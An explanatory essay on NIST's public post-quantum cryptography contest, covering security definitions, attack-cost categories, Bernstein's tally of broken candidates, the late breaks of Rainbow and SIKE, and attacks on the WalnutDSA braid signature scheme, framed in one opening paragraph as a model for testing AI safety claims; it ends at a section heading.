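# NIST's public contest for post-quantum cryptography as a model for testing AI safety claims

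## How does NIST's public contest test a cryptographic claim?

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the US agency that sets cryptographic standards for the federal government, and much of the world's software follows them. Since December 2016 it has run a public contest to find encryption and signature schemes that should stay secure once large quantum computers exist. Anyone may submit a scheme or attack one. Researchers spend years trying to show that the designers' security claims are false, and NIST standardises a few of the schemes that survive. AI developers make similar claims, such as that a system cannot or will not do something harmful, or that a safeguard prevents it. A finite number of failed attacks cannot prove the claim in either field. Cryptographers have had decades to work out how to deal with this problem, and the contest is the most elaborate method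 they have developed.

### Keys, signatures and the quantum threat

In older cryptography, two people had to share a secret key before they could write to each other safely. Public-key encryption removes that need. Each user generates a pair of keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it. Software mostly uses public-key encryption to agree on a short secret key, which a faster conventional cipher such as AES (the Advanced Encryption Standard) then uses to encrypt the data. Cryptographers call a scheme for agreeing on this key a key encapsulation mechanism, or KEM. To make a digital signature, the owner uses the private key to compute a tag for one particular document, and anyone with the public key can check that the tag matches the document. Phones run this check before they install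 a software update.

The two keys must be mathematically related, so in principle anyone can compute the private key from the public one. The user's only protection is that the computation takes too long. With RSA, one of the oldest schemes in wide use, an attacker would have to find the prime factors of a number hundreds of digits long. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could do this quickly. *Status Report on the Third Round of the NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization* (Alagic, Apon and colleagues, 2022) lists the common schemes that such a machine would put at risk: those built on factoring, discrete logarithms and elliptic curves. A quantum computer would do much less damage to ciphers like AES or to hash functions, which condense a message of any length into a short fingerprint. No publicly known quantum computer is big enough yet, but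 in October 2026 NIST set out the move away from the vulnerable schemes in *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues). According to *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026), that document deprecates RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography at every approved key size after 2030.

The replacements need a different hard problem. A popular one is "learning with errors". Take a secret list of whole numbers, *s*. Publish many equations about it, each consisting of a list of random coefficients *a* and a value

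*b* = ⟨*s*, *a*⟩ + *e* (mod *q*),

where ⟨*s*, *a*⟩ means "multiply the matching entries and add up", *e* is a small random error, and "mod *q*" means that only the remainder after division by *q* counts. Without the errors, the elimination method taught in school recovers *s*. With them, each step of elimination makes the errors bigger until they drown the answer, and nobody has found a fast way round this. Kyber, which NIST chose as its main KEM, uses a structured version of the problem with *q* = 3329.

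Cryptographers believe these problems are hard because nobody has found a fast way to solve them. No one has proved that learning with errors is hard, or that factoring is hard for ordinary computers. Cryptographers call such an unproved belief a hardness assumption. Mathematicians have shown that the general forms of several of these problems are "NP-hard", meaning roughly that a fast method for them would also solve a huge family of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. But those results concern the worst cases, so they don't show that the particular cases used in a cryptographic scheme are hard. Alagic and colleagues point out that the NP-hardness results don't apply to practical lattice schemes, the family to which Kyber belongs.

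So the evidence for a hardness assumption is largely that capable people have tried to refute it and failed. The evidence for Classic McEliece, one of the candidates, is about as good as such evidence gets. Its core dates from 1978, and the strongest attacks on it descend from a 1962 algorithm. Researchers have improved that algorithm many times, but Alagic and colleagues call the net effect "fairly modest" and trace most of the change in real security to results more than thirty years old. A problem proposed five years ago may be just as hard, but its record is short, and if few people have attacked it, that record is hardly evidence at all. A contest can at least get more people to attack it.

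### What counts as a break

Attackers and designers could argue forever about whether a scheme is "secure" if the word had no fixed meaning. Cryptographers fix it with a security definition, a precise account of what an attacker may see and do and of what counts as success. The one for signatures takes the form of a game:

1. A referee generates a fresh key pair and gives the attacker the public key.
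2. The attacker picks any message and receives a valid signature on it. It does this again and again, choosing each message in the light of the earlier answers.
3. The attacker hands over one message with a signature. It wins if the signature passes the ordinary check and the message is not among those already signed.

When estimating a signature scheme's strength, NIST assumed that an attacker could obtain signatures on up to 2^64 (about 18 billion billion) messages of their choosing, far more than a real criminal could get from a bank. The forged message may also be gibberish. Both conditions deliberately favour the attacker, because a scheme that withstands this attack should also withstand someone who has less access and wants a more useful forgery. Anyone can easily verify a forgery on their own computer.

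In the security definition for encryption, an attacker submits two messages, receives an encryption of one, and must tell which one was encrypted. The attacker can also request the decryption of any other ciphertext. NIST's *Security (Evaluation Criteria)*, part of the 2016 call for candidates, describes each security definition as "a statement of what NIST will consider to be a relevant attack".

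These games omit much of what goes wrong in practice. A side-channel attack recovers the key from the time or power a chip uses, which the attacker in the game cannot measure. Programmers also make mistakes, reuse keys and rely on faulty random number generators. NIST listed resistance to all of this as desirable, but conceded that resistance to misuse was "ill-defined". Nobody can refute a claim of misuse resistance the way one forged signature refutes a claim of unforgeability.

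### How much work a break must take

Given unlimited time, an attacker can win any of these games by trying every key, so a security claim must also specify how much computation an attack requires. NIST set up five broad categories rather than asking for exact "bits of security", because nobody could predict what quantum computers would cost or how fast they would run. The minimum for each category is the computation needed for a well-studied brute-force attack, either a search for an AES key or a search for a collision (two inputs with the same fingerprint) in a standard hash function. NIST measured this computation in gates, which are elementary logical steps.

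| Category | An attack must cost at least as much as | Classical gates | Quantum gates (*D* = longest allowed run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | finding an AES-128 key | 2^143 | 2^170 / *D* |
| 2 | finding a collision in SHA3-256 | 2^146 | none given |
| 3 | finding an AES-192 key | 2^207 | 2^233 / *D* |
| 4 | finding a collision in SHA3-384 | 2^210 | none given |
| 5 | finding an AES-256 key | 2^272 | 2^298 / *D* |

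AES-128 has 2^128 possible keys, so the estimate of 2^143 gates allows about 2^15, or 33,000, for trying each key. The total is roughly a 1 followed by 43 zeros. According to a mailing-list post, *Update on category 1 security*, such an attack would take something like a million to ten billion times more resources than a nation state might manage.

The quantum column depends on *D* because Grover's algorithm, the quantum method for searching keys, needs one very long unbroken run. An attacker who cannot keep a machine running that long has to split the search among many machines and loses much of the quantum advantage. If *D* is 2^40 gates, about a year's work for the quantum computers engineers envisioned in 2016, the AES-128 search takes 2^130 quantum gates. Raising *D* to 2^64 reduces this to 2^106.

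Designers assign each parameter set, a specific choice of sizes for the scheme, to a security category that sets how much computation an attack should need. A published attack that wins the security game with less computation is a break, even if nobody has the computing power to run it. A claim can therefore be refuted long before any user is in danger.

The boundaries between categories are less clear than the table suggests. To count as category 1, a parameter set must take more resources to attack than AES-128 under every plausible way to weigh gates, memory, energy and time against each other, and experts disagree about what is plausible. During the third round, improved attacks seemed to put all three of Kyber's parameter sets slightly below their claimed categories, if one ignores the resources an attacker needs to access memory. Alagic and colleagues report that the Kyber team's own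 analysis found the sets would probably meet their targets in any model that accounted for memory realistically. NIST had to use judgement in selecting Kyber, because the definition alone could not settle the question.

### What a proof adds

Many submissions come with a mathematical proof of security, though NIST did not require one. Such a proof shows how to turn any attack that wins the game into a method for solving the underlying hard problem, so if the problem is hard, no such attack exists. Reviewers can then concentrate on the problem and worry less about how the scheme uses it. NIST told submitters that proofs generally rest on unproven assumptions but can rule out common classes of attack or tie a new scheme to an older and better studied problem.

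A proof is worthless if its assumption is false, and it can also have subtler gaps. Many proofs treat the hash function as perfectly random, so they cover only attackers who don't exploit its inner workings. Some proofs are loose, meaning that winning the game might take far less work than solving the problem, and at realistic key sizes a loose proof may guarantee little. Kyber's proof is tight in the standard idealised setting but loose once the attacker can query the hash function with a quantum computer. A proof can also depend on a quantity that nobody has determined. BIKE, a KEM based on error-correcting codes, occasionally fails to decrypt a message. Its security against the stronger kind of attacker requires those failures to be extremely rare, and by 2022 nobody had found an upper bound on how often they happen.

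### Entering the contest

NIST had already used open contests to choose AES in 2000, from 15 candidates, and the hash function SHA-3 in 2012, each after years of public attack. In 2016 it announced that the post-quantum contest would resemble those two. Security remained the first criterion, ahead of efficiency. Unlike in the earlier contests, NIST planned to choose several winners from different mathematical families, so that a single discovery could not break them all. It also asked for side-channel research during the contest, whereas since AES most of that research had come in the decades after a standard was adopted. Researchers produced more than thirty such studies by the end of the third round.

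NIST took public comment on the contest's rules before making them final. Chen, of NIST's post-quantum team, says the draft came out in August 2016 and comments closed in September. The final call, NIST's *Announcing Request for Nominations for Public-Key Post-Quantum Cryptographic Algorithms* (2016), invited "any interested party" to submit candidates by 30 November 2017.

NIST's *Algorithm Specifications and Supporting Documentation* lists what entrants had to submit, starting with a complete specification that explains every important design decision. Designers had to say where any constants came from, to help rule out a hidden back door. They also had to supply working code, measurements of speed and memory, and test values (inputs paired with correct outputs) that anyone could use to check an implementation. For each parameter set, they had to name a security definition and a category,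 and give reasons. Finally, they had to summarise the known attacks and estimate the computing resources each would need. Here a team typically argues that every published attack fails or needs too many resources to be practical, as the designers of the signature scheme WalnutDSA did.

These materials give an outsider most of what an attack needs: the full design, running code, a security estimate to beat and a reading list. NIST also encouraged teams to publish deliberately weak parameter sets. An attack that would take longer than the age of the universe at full size may finish in an afternoon on a small version, so a reviewer can run it, check that it works and measure how the running time grows, instead of relying only on argument.

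In these contests, "accepted by NIST" means that a submission was complete, not that NIST had judged the scheme secure. For the later signature contest, *Status Report on the First Round of the Additional Digital Signature Schemes* (Alagic, Bros and colleagues, 2024) gives the only admission criteria as code, test values, a written specification and intellectual property statements. Cryptanalysis, the study of how to defeat such schemes, played no part in admission.

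### Years of review

Once NIST has posted the packages, anyone can file an official comment on any candidate. NIST promises on its *Round 1 Submissions* page to post all relevant comments in full, and comments also pass between that page and pqc-forum, an open mailing list where much of the argument happens. In a typical thread from May 2026, *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates*, NIST announced its latest shortlist, and a little over two hours later Thom Wiggers replied that he had already added it to a public comparison tool. John Preuß Mattsson welcomed NIST's plan to hold general-purpose signatures to a stricter definition, under which a second valid signature on an already signed message also counts as a forgery. He then asked whether a passage in NIST's report meant that some schemes could become standards without another round. Daniel Apon, formerly of NIST, answered that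 understanding the newer assumptions was work for the international research community and that "NIST would adjudicate", which fairly describes the division of labour throughout the contest.

Between rounds, NIST lets teams make small changes, which it calls "tweaks", but forbids major redesigns. At the beginning of the third round, the Kyber team increased the random noise in its smallest parameter set, partly at NIST's suggestion, to make one line of attack harder. The team behind the signature scheme SNOVA revised some of its parameter sets after an attack on them, and a second attack followed. NIST kept SNOVA in the contest because some of the original sets had survived both attacks. Tweaks let a good design stay in the contest when its parameters were badly chosen, but years of failed attacks on the old version are weaker evidence that the new one is secure.

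Teams can also merge or withdraw their candidates. Classic McEliece absorbed a rival called NTS-KEM, and the signature schemes MIRA and MiRitH merged to become Mirath. Five of the first 69 candidates were withdrawn during the opening round. Withdrawal is voluntary, so that figure is a poor measure of quality; researchers have now broken about half of the 69.

At the end of each round, NIST publishes a status report giving its reasons, not all of which are technical. Three lattice KEMs reached the third round with no serious known weaknesses. Alagic and colleagues explain that NIST chose Kyber because it was fast, because its hardness assumption looked "marginally more convincing", and because NIST was negotiating agreements to resolve the relevant patent issues. Losing teams may get less explanation, since the 2024 report concentrates on why NIST kept the schemes it did.

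### From 82 submissions to the first standards

| Stage | Main contest | Later signature contest |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 82 (November 2017) | 50 (June 2023) |
| Accepted for round one | 69 (December 2017) | 40 (July 2023) |
| Round two | 26 (January 2019) | 14 (October 2024) |
| Round three | 15 (July 2020) | 9 (May 2026), now 8 |
| Chosen for standards | 4 (July 2022) | none yet |
| Finished standards | 3 (August 2024) | none yet |

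Round three of the main contest had seven finalists, which NIST thought most likely to be ready soon, and eight alternates, which were slower or needed more study. In July 2022 NIST picked Kyber for key establishment and three signature schemes, Dilithium, Falcon and SPHINCS+, and moved four other KEMs to a fourth round. NIST (2024) published the first three finished standards, based on Kyber, Dilithium and SPHINCS+, on 13 August 2024. Falcon's standard was still in draft in August 2026, according to Encryption Consulting (2026). The original plan Chen presented allowed three to five years for analysis, with draft standards two years later. NIST made its first choices four years and seven months after the deadline, so the schedule held up well. NIST has been slower to diversify the mathematics behind its standards. Bureaucracy Times' *The Government Wants You to Hurry. The Backup Plan Isn't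 Built* (2026) notes that the two main standards belong to the same mathematical family, and that the key exchange backup from a different family is still unfinished.

The same worry led to the second contest. After the 2022 choices, no signature candidates remained under study, and two of the three winning signature schemes relied on lattices. NIST therefore called for new signature schemes that year, preferably not based on lattices, and told entrants they would need a large performance advantage over the schemes it had already chosen. It received fifty submission packages. Alagic, Bros and colleagues (2026, NIST IR 8610) list the nine schemes that reached round three: FAEST, HAWK, MAYO, MQOM, QR-UOV, SDitH, SNOVA, SQIsign and UOV. HAWK's team has since withdrawn it, according to NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* (updated October 2026), leaving eight.

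NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* allows about two years for this round, with another conference in 2027. Four of the eight remaining candidates (MAYO, QR-UOV, SNOVA and UOV) are multivariate schemes, which depend on the difficulty of solving many quadratic equations in many unknowns at once. NIST has said it is unlikely to standardise any of these four without a further round.

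## How many candidates were broken, and how late?

NIST's caution about the multivariate schemes comes after researchers broke about half of the contest's first 69 candidates, two of them more than four years into the contest. The fullest count is in Daniel J. Bernstein's *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (2023), which covers attacks published up to 1 November 2023. There seems to be no later count of the same candidates. Bernstein is not neutral. He co-designed several candidates, including Classic McEliece and SPHINCS+, helped to break others, and has gone to court for NIST's internal records. But he gives a verdict on every candidate and cites the attack behind every break, so readers can check his count.

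### What Bernstein counted as a break

Bernstein judged each candidate as submitted in 2017, at its smallest parameter set, against the security definition its designers had chosen. A candidate counts as broken if a published attack needs less computation than a search for an AES-128 key, which NIST estimates at 2^143 gates. Software bugs and side-channel attacks don't count. If the literature leaves unclear how much computation an attack needs, the candidate counts as unbroken. Bernstein warns repeatedly that the true failure rates could therefore be much higher than those he reports.

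Some attacks succeed only occasionally, and for these Bernstein divides the number of operations by the chance of success. For example, an attack on LEDAcrypt, a merger of two candidates, could recover about one key in 2^47.7, using about 2^49.2 AES operations per key tried. An attacker trying many users' keys would therefore need around 2^97 operations for each success, far fewer than the 2^128 needed to search every AES-128 key.

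NIST's own staff have been less lenient than Bernstein in at least one case. *NIST standardization of additional signature schemes* (Moody, 2023), a conference talk by the head of NIST's post-quantum project, describes the signature scheme GeMSS as broken in November 2020, but Bernstein leaves it out of his total of broken candidates. The attack did much more damage to parameter sets the GeMSS team had added later than to the smallest set of 2017, and how much computation it needs against that set remains unclear. Kyber also counts as unbroken, although its own team estimated that attacking its smallest set would take between 2^135 and 2^165 gates, and the low end of that range is below the security threshold.

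Few of the verdicts depend on such fine distinctions. Bernstein lists the attack as demonstrated for 20 of the 33 broken candidates. For the other 13, the estimated work ranges from 2^35 to 2^121, on a scale where the AES-128 search takes 2^128. Only EMBLEM, at 2^121, is near the threshold, and without it the total would be 32.

### Half the field

| Group | Candidates | Broken by November 2023 | Share |
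|---|---|---|---|
| All accepted in 2017 | 69 | 33 | 48% |
| Unbroken at the end of round one | 48 | 12 | 25% |
| Of those 48, chosen by NIST for round two | 28 | 10 | 36% |
| Of those 48, dropped by NIST | 20 | 2 | 10% |

Bernstein writes at one point that cryptanalysts broke 20 candidates during round one, but his list and tables contain 21, and the totals above are based on 21. NIST's official list for round two has 26 names, while the table has 28. Bernstein splits the mergers on NIST's list back into the original submissions. He also leaves out Round5 and a revised Picnic because their teams had already redesigned them to avoid known breaks.

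Many of the round-one attacks were severe. Forging a WalnutDSA signature took under a second, recovering an Edon-K secret took less than a minute, and breaking DAGS took 20 minutes. Attacks on HK17, Lepton and McNie were public before the end of 2017, within weeks of NIST posting the submissions.

Of the 48 candidates that survived a year of public attack, 12 were broken afterwards. Weak entrants might explain the early failures, but they can't explain these later ones. If each of the 48 had had a one-in-ten chance of being broken, independently of the others, 12 or more would be broken in only about one in 450 contests.

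Bernstein had previously estimated from the 15 candidates in the earlier AES contest that about a third of new ciphers are broken within 12 months. The post-quantum contest had a similar rate, with 21 of 69 candidates, or 30%, broken in roughly 13 months. Of the 12 broken later, ten were broken by attacks that Bernstein cites from 2020, and the last two, Rainbow and SIKE, by attacks from 2022.

None of these breaks came from a quantum attack, although the contest exists because of quantum computers. Bernstein suggests that NIST's rules may be part of the reason. Searching for an AES-128 key takes about 2^128 ordinary operations or 2^64 quantum ones, and an attack that beats either figure counts as a break. For almost every candidate, the best known attacks have come closer to beating the ordinary figure than the quantum one, so a researcher who wants a break has a better chance with an ordinary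 attack. One team that found a faster lattice algorithm estimated that its quantum version would beat earlier quantum attacks over much of the relevant range. The team stressed that no claimed security level had fallen, since each level has both an ordinary and a quantum threshold. The first detailed analysis of the resources that quantum method needs took years to appear. It's also possible that quantum attacks don't help against these schemes, or that they are too hard to find.

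### Did NIST choose the weaker schemes?

The most awkward result for NIST is that a higher share of the schemes it chose have failed than of those it dropped. Ten of the 28 it chose have been broken, against two of the 20 it dropped (last two rows of the table). Bernstein calculates that a random choice would have had less than a 1% chance of including ten or more failures while no more than 12 of the 48 failed.

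That figure makes the evidence look stronger than it is. If 28 of the 48 candidates were drawn at random, the draw would include at least ten of the 12 failures about 4% of the time. Even this calculation assumes that candidates fail independently, and Bernstein himself points out that they don't. NIST's choices included LAKE, LOCKER, Ouroboros-R and RQC, which all relied on the same type of error-correcting code, one that measures errors by the rank of a matrix. A single 2020 paper broke all four. If the four count as one scheme, 7 of NIST's 25 choices have failed (28%), compared with 9 of the whole group of 45 survivors (20%).

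Other failures were linked too. One attack broke both halves of LEDAcrypt, and one paper broke BIG QUAKE and Round2, the only two failures among the schemes NIST dropped. Among the doubtful cases, the attack on GeMSS also applies to Gui and DualModeMS, two dropped schemes from the same family.

| Way of counting | NIST's choices | Dropped schemes | Chance of a random choice doing at least as badly |
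|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein's count | 10 of 28 (36%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 4% |
| Four rank-based schemes as one | 7 of 25 (28%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 13% |
| The two other pairs as one each, too | 6 of 24 (25%) | 1 of 19 (5%) | 9% |
| Bernstein's count plus GeMSS, Gui and DualModeMS | 11 of 28 (39%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 13% |

NIST's choices do worse on every line, but after these adjustments the numbers are small enough that luck is a reasonable explanation. There is also no sign that NIST did better than it would have by choosing at random, which is uncomfortable for an agency that puts security first.

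Bernstein offers two possible explanations for the gap, if it is real. NIST may have favoured fast schemes, and fast schemes may be less secure, perhaps because designers get speed by adding structure that attackers can exploit or by cutting safety margins. He has no direct evidence that NIST had this preference or that fast schemes are less secure. Or researchers may have attacked NIST's choices harder because NIST had chosen them. Breaking a scheme that may become a world standard does far more for a researcher's career than breaking one that NIST has already dropped, which hardly anyone will notice.

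There is some evidence for the second explanation. The researchers who attacked the GeMSS family calculated concrete figures for GeMSS, which was still in the contest, but not for Gui or DualModeMS. The paper that broke BIG QUAKE and Round2 examined the contest's KEMs in general, not dropped schemes in particular. But several dropped schemes closely resemble chosen ones, so attacks on the chosen schemes also test their relatives to some extent. Gravity-SPHINCS, for instance, is very similar to SPHINCS+, and QC-MDPC to BIKE. Six more breaks among the 20 dropped schemes, with no more among the chosen ones, would reverse the comparison. Nobody can say how many of the dropped schemes are weak unless someone spends serious time attacking them.

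### The dispute over NIST's reasons

NIST could help settle the speed question by publishing how it weighed speed against security in 2019, which Bernstein complains it has never done. According to him, its report on round one lists attractive features of the chosen schemes but not how much each counted, and leaves out the schemes it dropped. In a talk, NIST named the broken submissions and called three others too inefficient, which leaves 17 unbroken candidates dropped without a stated reason. Some reasons have emerged only through requests under the US Freedom of Information Act. The released papers, some marked "not for public distribution", include NIST's rationale for rejecting BIG QUAKE. Bernstein contrasts this with NIST's public assurance that "We've shown all our work."

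In their 2024 NIST report on the signature contest, Alagic and colleagues openly concentrate on the schemes NIST kept. They considered the quantity, quality and maturity of the analysis behind each candidate, including work on similar schemes, and they wanted a varied field. In a few cases they chose a design partly for its "uniqueness and elegance". Bernstein had objected to that phrase in the 2019 report, because nobody can measure elegance or check whether elegant schemes are safer.

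Bernstein's complaint is factually correct. Anyone can check why a broken scheme failed, because the attack is public, but outsiders can't tell why NIST preferred one unbroken scheme to another. NIST may still have chosen well, but outsiders can't learn much from its choices about how to choose better.

### Two late failures

Rainbow was a multivariate signature scheme, a variant of the older scheme UOV with extra structure to make its keys smaller. After two rounds, in July 2020, NIST named it one of three signature finalists, alongside Dilithium and Falcon. In February 2022 Ward Beullens published an attack that computes the secret key from the public key. The attack took 53 hours on average on an ordinary laptop against the category 1 parameters. By then Rainbow had been open to public attack for over four years, and NIST could have selected it a few months later.

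NIST did not select Rainbow that July. It already had doubts about the signature schemes it had to choose from. According to Moody, cryptanalysis during the third round led NIST to ask the public in January 2021 about standardising SPHINCS+ and about a way to bring in new signature schemes. NIST later did both. SPHINCS+ is slow and its signatures are large, but NIST chose it because its security is solid and it doesn't depend on lattices.

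SIKE, a KEM, lasted slightly longer. Its secret is an isogeny, a map between two elliptic curves. SIKE reached the third round as an alternate, and on 5 July 2022 NIST moved it to the fourth round for more study. At the end of that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that broke the category 1 parameters in about ten minutes on a single processor core. Luciano Maino and Chloe Martindale independently found a fast attack. By 2023 other researchers could recover a secret in 11 seconds at a much larger parameter set.

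Bigger parameters could not fix SIKE, because the attackers had exploited its design. To agree on a key, SIKE's users had to publish where a secret map sends certain points, and the attackers used that information to find the map. Alagic and colleagues report that attempts to patch the weakness failed. The signature scheme SQIsign also uses isogenies, but it doesn't reveal this information, and the attack doesn't work on it.

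NIST planned three to five years of analysis. If it had finished after three, in late 2020, neither attack would have existed yet, and Rainbow, which was a finalist, might now be a standard.

### Broken designs and broken parameters

SIKE failed completely. In other cases the attackers showed only that the designers had set the parameters too low or made a fixable mistake. Bernstein counts both kinds as breaks because he judges only the 2017 versions, so his 33 breaks include some designs that could be repaired.

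An attacker who had collected 2^57 Picnic signatures could recover a key with an estimated 2^64 operations. Picnic's designers produced a version that avoided the attack, and it reached the third round. Round5 combined Round2 with parts of HILA5, leaving out those that had made HILA5 vulnerable. The attack on the rank-based schemes took an estimated 2^70 to 2^93 operations, so larger parameters might have restored their security, but with longer keys. NIST didn't take these schemes into the third round, but the signature scheme RYDE used the same underlying problem in 2023. Alagic and colleagues describe RYDE's hardness assumption as "seemingly conservative".

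Repairs don't always last. DME's designers replaced the original scheme several times, and researchers broke various newer versions too. Even a repair that works can make a scheme less practical, because larger parameters usually mean longer keys or slower signing. A scheme that entered the contest for its small size may then have little advantage left.

### Attacks on the 40 signature candidates

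Nobody seems to have published a count like Bernstein's for the 40 signature schemes that NIST accepted in 2023. Moody (2023), in *Onramp submissions are posted!*, told the mailing list that NIST already knew of attacks affecting the security claims of some submissions when it accepted them. He didn't say which. By October he had a slide of reported attacks and implementation bugs, which are different things under any strict definition of a break.

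The 2024 status report doesn't give a total either. Besides the two attacks on SNOVA, it mentions attacks on VOX, a multivariate candidate that NIST dropped, and a smaller problem with SDitH, whose designers had overestimated its security by a few bits and corrected the parameters. For most of the dropped candidates, the report doesn't indicate whether the reason was an attack, poor performance or something else.

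Later accounts add two more schemes, MAYO and UOV. *A look at the latest post-quantum signature standardization candidates*, written in late 2024 by the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, reports that the MAYO team adjusted its parameters slightly in response to a new general attack on multivariate equations. Cloudflare's *ML-DSA will have to do*, from June 2026, reports that QR-UOV is the only multivariate scheme still in the contest whose original parameters needed no change, which implies that UOV's parameters changed too. A line of attack first published in 2025 has reduced UOV's security by about 15 bits, so an attack now takes about 33,000 times less work. Slightly larger keys and signatures make up for the loss.

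Attacks have damaged SNOVA the most. After an attack in 2026, Wiggers marked six of its parameter sets as broken in his public comparison tool and put a warning on two more, including the one Cloudflare treats as SNOVA's main set. Cloudflare observes that the SNOVA team has responded to each attack by changing the scheme's structure and proposing an even more efficient version, while MAYO's basic design has stayed the same.

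These accounts show that attacks weakened at least four of the 40: SNOVA, VOX, MAYO and UOV. HAWK, which its team withdrew in 2026, would make five. The real number is almost certainly higher, given Moody's admission and NIST's silence about most of the dropped schemes, so comparing four or five out of 40 with 33 out of 69 doesn't show that designers have improved.

### How much is survival worth?

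Cloudflare thinks SIKE's failure shows the contest working well. Researchers already had doubts about the extra points SIKE published, so NIST ordered more study instead of writing a standard, and the attack came during that study. The same argument applies to the whole contest, since all 33 breaks came before NIST had published a finished standard, and as of June 2026 none of the four schemes it chose in 2022 had been broken.

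Bernstein would reply that any selection process that excludes already broken schemes looks perfect on the day of the choice. Failures appear only later, and four schemes are a small sample. Even if each had an independent 50% chance of failing, all four would survive one time in 16.

Of the 69 candidates, 30% were broken in round one. Of the 48 that remained, ten (21%) were broken in 2020. Of the 38 left after that, only two (5%) had been broken by November 2023. These figures exaggerate how much safer a scheme was after surviving three years than after surviving one, because by 2020 NIST had dropped most of the 38 and few people were still attacking those. The 15 schemes in the third round were the ones researchers cared about, and they had already been through more than two and a half years of review. Two of the 15 were broken within the next two years, or three if one accepts Moody's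 verdict on GeMSS. Schemes under serious attack therefore still had a 13% to 20% risk of being broken after the first rounds, which is too high for something that will protect most of the world's communications.

That risk can continue after NIST chooses a scheme. In *Understanding lattice risks* (2026), a post on the cr.yp.to blog, Bernstein describes how lattice schemes have lost security a few bits at a time. A 2010 paper proposed lattices of dimension 256, which were supposed to take about 2^150 operations to break. Attacks then improved in so many small steps that FrodoKEM, a cautious descendant of that design, uses far larger dimensions. Two more speed-ups appeared in late 2025, and a February 2026 paper reports using the special structure of Kyber's standardised form to reduce its security by a few bits. Cloudflare accepts that lattices have lost more security than UOV over the past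 25 years, but says the losses have slowed and the lattice schemes now in production have a margin for further losses.

More than half of the traffic Cloudflare handles now uses Kyber's standardised form, so a serious attack on it could no longer count as a success for the contest. Bernstein advises running the new scheme together with an older elliptic-curve scheme, so that an attacker has to break both. Many internet connections already use this combination, though in mid-2026 members of the internet's main standards body were voting on whether to endorse Kyber on its own.

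## What was a claim of resistance to known attacks worth?

The designers of all 33 broken candidates had to address the attacks known at the time, and each claimed a level of security that those attacks should not have been able to beat. The public exchange between the designers of the signature scheme WalnutDSA and their critics from 2017 to 2019 shows how such a claim can go wrong. The scheme belonged to SecureRF, a Connecticut company that made security software for very small processors. It had worked with Intel on an implementation and had won an industry award in 2017. WalnutDSA had the smallest combined public key and signature of any signature scheme in the contest.

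### Braids, and why their order matters

A braid group is a system for calculating with braids instead of numbers. A braid might have eight strings hanging side by side, with neighbouring strings crossing over or under each other on the way down. Two braids count as the same if you can slide the strings of one into the pattern of the other without cutting them or passing one through another. To multiply two braids, you attach the second to the bottom of the first. The order usually matters, unlike with ordinary numbers, where 3 × 5 equals 5 × 3. For example, crossing strings 1 and 2 and then strings 2 and 3 gives a different braid from making those crossings in the reverse order. Mathematicians call such a group non-commutative.

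Designers hoped this would defeat quantum computers. *A Practical Cryptanalysis of WalnutDSA* (Hart, Kim and colleagues, 2018) explains that the problem Shor's quantum method solves is easy for a quantum computer in any finite group where the order of multiplication doesn't matter, but so far looks much harder where it does. Each braid can also be written in infinitely many ways, so a program can rewrite a product of braids until nobody can see which ones went into it. *Defeating the Buellens-Blackburn Attacks on WalnutDSA*, by WalnutDSA's designers Anshel, Atkins and colleagues, calls this rewriting "a core tool in group theoretic cryptography".

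A WalnutDSA private key consists of two secret braids, *s*₁ and *s*₂. The public key comes from running each through an operation called E-Multiplication, which processes a braid one crossing at a time. At each crossing it multiplies an 8-by-8 table of numbers by another table that depends on the crossing, and updates a list of each string's current position. The final table and list are the output. A computer can do this very quickly, but SecureRF believed that working backwards from the output to a braid that produces it would take too much computation to be practical.

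The signature on a document *d* is essentially the braid

*s*₁⁻¹ · *E*(*d*) · *s*₂,

where *E*(*d*) is a braid computed from the document and *s*₁⁻¹ is the braid that undoes *s*₁. Anyone can apply E-Multiplication to the signature and compare the result with the public key. Written out like this, the signature would reveal the secret braids at its two ends. The signer therefore inserts "cloaking elements", extra braids that have no effect on E-Multiplication, and then rewrites the whole product.

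### The earlier braid schemes

In 1999 Iris Anshel, Michael Anshel and Dorian Goldfeld published a way to agree on a secret key using groups such as these. Iris Anshel and Goldfeld later helped to design WalnutDSA. Ko and colleagues proposed another braid scheme in 2000. Both relied on variants of one problem: given two braids *u* and *w*, find a braid *v* for which *w* = *v*⁻¹*uv*. Attackers found that the lengths of the published braids revealed information about the secret. They also translated braids into matrices, which they could analyze with ordinary linear algebra. According to Hart and colleagues, such attacks made the early schemes impractical.

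SecureRF then promoted the Algebraic Eraser, a 2006 design that introduced E-Multiplication. Kalka, Teicher and Tsaban found an attack on it that worked for parameters of any size, and Myasnikov and Ushakov attacked SecureRF's version. In 2016 Ben-Zvi, Blackburn and Tsaban published a complete attack on one version. In 2017 WalnutDSA's four designers published Kayawood, a key-agreement scheme, and Kotov, Menshov and Ushakov attacked it in 2018.

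WalnutDSA's designers knew about the older attacks and added the cloaking elements to stop some of them. Their claim of resistance largely held for the attacks of the previous two decades. Their critics conceded that the linear-algebra methods, which had done the most damage to earlier schemes, did not seem to work against WalnutDSA.

### Six weeks before the deadline

On 17 October 2017 Hart and colleagues emailed SecureRF the full details of a new attack. Given a few valid signatures on random messages, it could forge a signature on any message in about two minutes. It worked because valid signatures could be combined into new valid ones, which reduced forgery to a different problem in a group of matrices, and that problem turned out to be easy. The attackers never had to reverse E-Multiplication or remove the cloaking elements.

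SecureRF confirmed two days later that the attack worked, and the researchers agreed to delay publication until late November. The first public version, Hart, Kim and colleagues (2017), appeared on a preprint archive on 30 November, the day of NIST's deadline.

According to SecureRF, the shortest forgery was more than a billion times longer than a genuine signature, so a limit on length would reject it. The company told the researchers that its products had always had such a limit. For the NIST submission, it kept a length limit and changed the scheme to use two secret braids instead of one, so that the researchers' argument for combining signatures no longer applied. Hart and colleagues thought a length limit or larger parameters would stop the attack for the time being, but warned that improved versions of it might get past both.

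### Forgeries in under a second

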